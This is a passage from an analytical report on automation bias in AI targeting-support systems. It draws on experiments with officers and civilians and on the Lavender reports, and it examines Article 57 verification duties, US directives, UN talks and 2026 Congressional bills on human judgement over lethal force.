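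Explanations that increase people's trust in software are useful only if they also help people reject its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that warns that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the rocket case, the software might explain the orchard truck's score of 0.91 by showing its outline, its hot engine and its position under trees. Even if all three were accurate, the officer would still not know about the photograph of a crane. An explanation that included the strongest evidence against each identification would be a better safeguard.

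The Israeli results may be compatible with reports that officers in Gaza approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds. Those officers described orders to accept the software's output and pressure for more targets, and people who prefer human intelligence in a survey may still follow such orders in a war.

An earlier study also found that soldiers preferred people to machines when the stakes were high. In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that soldiers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when ground forces were under fire. Brookings' *Trust but verify* notes that others, especially drone operators, contested the finding. The finding is also only indirect evidence about AI, because human crews fly these drones remotely. Soldiers who prefer a pilot overhead may be worried about what a remote crew can see or whether it shares their danger, rather than who or what makes the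 decision.

### Trainee officers and labels on a screen

Software can also influence a decision without recommending anything, for instance by labelling an object as a rifle. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested the effect of such labels on 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*).

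Each participant acted as a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away with a remote-controlled weapon. They watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached or walked past. They could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. The stranger turned out to be holding either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. Some clips had labels like those the commercial system Athena AI produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

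The labels made no statistically significant difference. The team suspected that the video had been too clear for anyone to need them, so it dimmed and blurred the clips for the last 27 participants. The fuller account by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, gives the share of correct decisions:

| | Clear video (54 people) | Blurred video (27 people) |
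| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No labels | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong labels | 75.9% | 72.2% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report these percentages for one of the two sets of clips, but the percentages average to the overall results, so they probably cover both sets.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. When the video was clear, people were right 2.7 percentage points more often with correct labels than with wrong ones. If we treat every decision as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 points less to 11 points more. For the blurred video, it runs from about 15 points less to 9 points more.

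Correct labels didn't noticeably improve decisions overall, even though people made many mistakes that the labels could have prevented. In one set of clips, many people mistook an unusually shaped camera for a weapon. According to the researchers' model, someone watching the clear video was 94 per cent likely to decide correctly about a person in military clothing with a rifle, but only 32 per cent likely if the same person held the camera. The model didn't include a test of whether correct labels helped more in the camera clips than in the others, where most people were right anyway.

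Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that participants hesitated to shoot. With clear video, they report 96.1 per cent accuracy when the right decision was to hold fire and 68.9 per cent when it was to shoot. Those figures are hard to reconcile with so many people shooting at a camera. They do fit the model if they mean that 96.1 per cent of participants' decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot were. In that case, nearly a third of the shots were at people who posed no threat.

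The participants had several reasons to ignore the labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and participants could also watch the stranger. The labels only described what was on the screen, so participants still had to decide whether to shoot. Similarly, in the earlier command simulation, an aid that was 80 per cent reliable did less harm when it organised information than when it gave advice.

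Participants noticed the labels. When the video was blurred and the label was wrong, 45 per cent of answers to a follow-up question described the label's effect on the decision as negative. Yet participants remained confident even in their wrong decisions. An army therefore couldn't rely on officers' confidence to decide which approvals need to be checked again.

### When people give way to a machine

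Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much more deference in two experiments with civilians, published in 2024. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answers. In most cases where it disagreed, they reversed both their identification and their decision about firing. Their accuracy fell substantially.

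Random advice lowers accuracy because it overturns more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time and the robot disagrees half the time, regardless of who is right. If that person accepts the robot's answer in two out of three disagreements, their accuracy falls from 70 to about 57 per cent.

These participants weren't soldiers, which could explain some of the difference from the cadets. They also had much less to check the advice against. When the robot gave its advice, they had only their memory of an image they had seen briefly, whereas the cadets had a guide to the aircraft and the Australian trainees had a video in front of them. People who are unsure and can't look again have more reason to listen to someone else, although in this case following the advice made them perform worse.

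A duty officer who opens the orchard file and sees the crane has something definite to weigh against the software's score. An officer who sees only the location and its score of 0.91 has even less to go on than Holbrook's participants, who had at least seen the image. Training soldiers to be sceptical may therefore help less than giving them evidence they can check quickly.

### From a few decisions to hundreds

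The cadets answered before they saw any advice. In some of the civilian experiments, answering first made people less likely to accept poor suggestions. A ranked list normally shows the machine's recommendation first. If the cadets had seen the word "hostile" before the aircraft, they might have followed more of the wrong advice, so 8.3 per cent may be too low an estimate for officers reading a list.

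A list also changes the effect of rejecting advice. A cadet who rejects "hostile" is left with "friendly", which is the right answer if the advice was wrong, but an officer who rejects the orchard still has four other trucks on the screen. Even an officer who distrusts the software may move down to the next entry, and so still choose from the machine's list. If the depot had been a crane as well, that distrust would not have prevented a mistaken strike. Experiments that offer only two answers can't measure how often this happens.

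None of the military studies compared hurried decisions with unhurried ones. Every cadet worked under a time limit, and so did every Australian trainee, since the clip ended whether or not they fired. Cadets followed wrong advice at a low rate, so people under time pressure don't always defer to advice, but we can't tell whether the cadets would have done better with a minute per aircraft.

The sessions were also too short to show how carefully someone reads a file after reviewing hundreds in a shift. Half the cadets finished the whole survey within 12 minutes, and the Australian session took about 20, including a questionnaire. The officer who told Bloomberg that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour would get through ten, the cadets' total, in under eight minutes.

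Officers on a long shift would also see the software be right repeatedly, unlike the cadets, whose adviser was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make significantly more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A better test would use the Israeli team's replica display with a ranked list, have officers review several hundred targets over a full shift, and put a wrong target first in a small share of the lists.

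Even such a test would leave out the instructions officers receive in war. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

Shereshevsky thinks the speed and scale of target production are more dangerous than deference. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue, on theoretical rather than experimental grounds, that armies have often held back from attacking lawful targets partly because they couldn't find or process them all, and that software removes this limit. In his illustration, a human-led process identifies 100 legitimate targets a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Officers who distrusted the software enough to reject half its proposals would still approve 9,125 targets a year, about 91 times as many as the human-led process identified.

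## What the laws of war and military policy ask of the person who approves

The laws of war govern how people choose and check each target, but they don't limit how many lawful targets an army may attack. The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but Wolf thinks its rule on checking targets is probably also customary law, which would bind them anyway.

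### Three duties in Article 57

Three of the article's duties matter most for ranked lists:

- **Constant care:** armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians throughout their operations.
- **Verification:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
- **Choice of objective:** when several military objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack should endanger civilians least.

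An officer can verify targets one at a time, but choosing the least dangerous objective requires comparing them. Suppose an air force needs to destroy one of three radars to open a route for its aircraft, and software ranks them by military value:

| Place | Radar | Military value | Expected civilian deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hotel roof | 9.1 | 12 |
| 2 | Hilltop | 8.9 | 0 |
| 3 | Factory yard | 8.8 | 3 |

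The three values are nearly equal, so the law requires the commander to choose the hilltop. If he accepts the top entry, he attacks the hotel. He could confirm that the radar on the roof is real, judge the expected deaths proportionate, and still breach the duty to choose the objective that endangers civilians least.

Including civilian harm in the score doesn't reliably solve this. If the software subtracts 0.01 points for each expected death, the hotel radar scores 8.98 and stays first. If it subtracts 0.02, the hotel radar falls to 8.86, below the hilltop radar, so whoever sets the penalty decides which one ranks first. A better display would group targets of similar value and order each group by expected harm, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as similar.

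The duty applies only when a choice is possible, and the United States has argued that it isn't absolute. An air force that had good reason to destroy all three radars, and enough bombs to do it, could say it had no choice to make. The rule may therefore matter less as armies become able to strike more of the targets on their lists.

### Verification at each stage

Wolf argues that the verification duty applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians. With a decision-support system, the stages are roughly these:

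1. Lawyers and commanders decide which kinds of people or objects they may lawfully attack.
2. The army chooses a method for sorting targets from non-targets, such as human analysts, software or both.
3. It chooses the features that mark a target, and how many of them are enough.
4. The software proposes targets, and a person confirms or rejects them.
5. People or software identify and locate the target for the attack.

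If the duty covered only some stages, carelessness at one could undo careful work at another. In Wolf's example, planners establish that a factory is a military objective, but pilots bomb from so high that they hit a similar civilian factory. In 1999 NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for a different building.

The officer who approves a target is therefore only one of the people with a duty to verify it. In the rocket case, someone decided that a truck's outline and a hot engine were enough for a high score, although a crane can have both. That decision affects every list the software produces.

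Wolf describes two ways for the officer to catch such a mistake. In a "plausibility test", the officer looks at some of the data the software used and asks whether its answer seems right. How well this works probably depends on the time available, working hours, training and how understandable the system is. The officer can also check a feature the software hasn't used, such as yesterday's photograph of the crane. This is likely to be more reliable under pressure because the officer has a specific question to answer, but the feature has to help distinguish real targets from mistakes. Lavender's check for men also used an extra feature, but it let through every man listed by mistake.

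The law requires only feasible checks. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable, considering both humanitarian and military needs. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if its humanitarian benefits outweigh its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff, risk to troops and missed targets.

Suppose a slower check would spare half of the civilians whom software wrongly proposes as targets. If the software wrongly proposes 200 people out of 1,000, the check spares 100 of them. If it wrongly proposes 10, the check spares five. The law might therefore require the delay in the first case but not in the second.

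An army can't make this comparison without knowing how often its software is wrong, and Wolf treats measuring the error rate as itself a precaution. An army that doesn't record which strikes its software proposed will struggle to measure it. Wolf's test also requires less checking as the software improves, which is when reviewers may already be paying less attention.

### Whether a fast tempo makes checks less feasible

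A commander who decides to hit 1,000 targets in a day leaves less time to check each one. It is disputed whether a longer check is still "feasible" at that pace.

Those who think a quick review can satisfy Article 57 can point out that speed has military value. A concentrated opening attack may destroy missiles before the enemy can fire them. Wolf treats slower operations and fewer reviewed targets as real military disadvantages, and Article 57 doesn't specify how many analysts an army must employ.

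The opposing argument is that commanders can't excuse themselves from a duty by making it hard to perform. Article 57 binds those who plan attacks, and planning includes setting the pace and staffing the checks. Wolf quotes a committee that examined NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the UN's Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The committee concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on potential targets. An army has to set up that system long before an officer reviews a target file.

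Dorsey and Bo argue that speed, cognitive bias and system error can distort oversight of decision-support systems, and that these systems may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They reject the assumption that the systems are benign because they merely assist people. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch warns of a gradual decline in civilian protection as states accept less human judgement and substitute probabilities for legal assessment.

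Whether a longer check reduces the number of targets reviewed depends on what the commander treats as fixed. Suppose reviewers have 4,000 minutes between them for 1,000 targets, and the army wants to give each target five minutes instead of four. The same staff would review only 800 targets, but with about two more reviewers working eight-hour shifts, they could still review all 1,000. A commander who blames the extra minute for the 200 unreviewed targets has assumed that nobody could have provided two more people.

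It also matters who sets the deadline. The duty officer has four minutes because the launcher will drive off. A building will usually still be there tomorrow, so waiting for a recent satellite image may do little harm, unless the enemy empties the building first. The argument that time pressure should not reduce the approver's duty is strongest for such fixed targets, because the haste comes mainly from the attacker's own plan.

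However generously "feasible" is read, the law sets minimum standards for an attack. Wolf writes that an attack without an extra precaution must still distinguish civilians from military targets and avoid disproportionate harm. If software makes mistakes extremely often and reviewers don't correct them, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

### US policy and the Political Declaration

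The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

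Under the 2023 text, a weapon counts as "semi-autonomous" rather than autonomous if its software finds and prioritises targets but an operator selects which to engage. Such weapons generally don't need the senior review required for autonomous ones. This leniency is reasonable only if the operator is really choosing.

Maven is a planning system rather than a weapon, so the directive may not cover it. A House proposal calls for guidelines on AI that supports or recommends targeting decisions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says the proposal would also put "some kind of governance" around the software used for strike planning in Iran.

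Small Wars Journal (2026) refers to an update of the directive under President Trump, who issued a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026. It is unclear whether this changed the definitions. The Arms Control Association still described the 2023 review process as existing policy in its July/August issue.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They undertake to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and can't do and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The commitment covers targeting software as well as weapons.

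But the declaration isn't legally binding and sets no standard for judging whether the training works. Among the West Point cadets and the civilian comparison group, knowledge of AI didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice. An army could satisfy the clause with a course on how AI works and still have officers who approve cranes as targets.

### The UN talks

Draft text from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons included measures to mitigate automation bias. The group agreed on elements of a possible instrument before a review conference in November 2026, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), but it is unclear whether those elements include the measures on automation bias.

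At the conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, governments gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The conference decides by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal.

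Even a binding treaty might not apply to ranked lists, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, whereas these lists need an officer's approval. A state could comply with the treaty and still let its officers accept the first entry every time.

### The AI Guardrails Act and the defence bill

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. The ban on unauthorised killing wouldn't address Sharkey's worry, because an officer who approves the orchard after a two-second glance has authorised the strike.

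By June, Slotkin was reportedly preparing to offer her bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* notes. The Senate Armed Services Committee based its draft largely on a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft essentially bans using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This repeats the directive's vague phrase, but the Arms Control Association describes more specific requirements as well:

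- Operators must be able to supervise a system and intervene or shut it down.
- The system must give them adequate monitoring data.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.
- It must also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records could be the most useful part for ranked lists, because they might help investigators work out how often reviewers accept wrong proposals.

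Bill text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would also make the Pentagon categorise each system by the level of human judgement needed to reduce risks, including harm to civilians. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand explicitly covers decision support. According to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), the bill counts support for lethal targeting as a high-consequence decision, which requires a designated person with documented authority and the practical ability to override the system. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the Senate proposals leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

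None of this had become law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate committee's bill stalled after a procedural vote failed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff were negotiating a compromise in November. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that the final text could appear within days, but it was not yet clear whether it would include the AI provisions. If Congress doesn't enact a bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire.

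Neither Article 57 nor any of the provisions described here sets a minimum review time, a workload limit or a rule on display order. The 2023 directive comes closest to a display rule by requiring an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but a ranked list would easily meet that requirement. A single minimum time would be hard to justify, because confirming a tank takes less time than investigating a house. Workload limits are more practical. EU rules, for example, normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing.

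### Proposals for stronger control

Governments could write Sharkey's conditions for approving an attack into law, but one of them, enough time to deliberate, is about as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment". A law could make it enforceable by requiring reviewers to catch a certain share of planted errors at the pace the army intends to use. An army that failed the test would have to slow down, add staff or improve its displays.

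Amoroso and Tamburrini propose varying control with the mission, which would avoid imposing the same delay on rocket defences as on attacks on houses. But some missions are hard to classify. Attacking a launcher parked in a village is as urgent as many defensive tasks and may be as dangerous to civilians as a strike on a house. An army would also be tempted to call more of its missions defensive.

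Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to address decision support as well as autonomous weapons, which would bring Lavender and Maven into the debate on meaningful human control. But decision support is a broad category, because nearly all military staff work uses software, including programs that calculate fuel. Gillibrand's focus on high-consequence decisions sensibly narrows the scope, though a designated officer who can override a list may still never do so.

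Another approach relies less on case-by-case approval and more on limits set before an attack. An army could fix a strict cut-off, ban certain kinds of targets, or confine a system to an area without civilians. At the UN talks, the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and for restrictions on the rest. Wolf likewise argues that many useful precautions don't depend on the approving officer, although he considers that officer essential.

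The case for early limits is partly arithmetical:

wrong targets approved = targets proposed × share that are wrong × (1 − share of those that reviewers catch)

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 10 per cent are wrong and reviewers catch 20 per cent of the mistakes. They approve 80 wrong targets. If training doubles their catch rate to 40 per cent, they approve 60. If a better choice of features instead halves the software's errors and reviewers still catch 20 per cent, they approve 40. Halving the error rate helps more than doubling the catch rate whenever reviewers initially catch less than a third of mistakes. Even if reviewers became less careful and caught only 10 per cent of the better software's errors, they would approve 45 wrong targets.

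Limits set in advance can't replace the final check, though, because someone who sets a cut-off in January can't know that a family will be visiting a house in March. Article 57 also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, so someone has to be watching for signs of either.

### How much delay is worth

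Commanders can reply that delay kills people too. A launcher that drives off may fire on a town an hour later, and troops waiting for support may die while an officer reads a file. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias is most intense in the same conditions that make autonomy militarily necessary. If so, officers are most likely to miss an error when waiting is most dangerous.

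Suppose an extra minute of checking on each of 100 decisions lets ten more launchers escape, and each is later used to kill two people, for a total of 20 deaths. If the checks prevent five mistaken strikes that would each have killed three people, they save 15 lives, so the extra minute does more harm than good. If those strikes would have hit homes and killed eight people each, the checks save 40 lives and the extra minute is worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and armies rarely publish the real ones.

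In an exercise, officers could review the same lists, with the same planted errors, for one, four or ten minutes per target, and the army could count how many errors they caught and how many correct targets they rejected. Wartime records could show how long each kind of target stayed in place, what the ones that escaped did next, and how many people died in mistaken strikes. The army would need to analyse mobile launchers and fixed buildings separately, because an average for both could overstate the risk of delaying strikes on buildings.

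Better figures wouldn't settle how much risk to its own people an army should accept to spare civilians on the other side. Wolf's test requires decision-makers to weigh military costs against humanitarian benefits, but it doesn't specify their relative weight.
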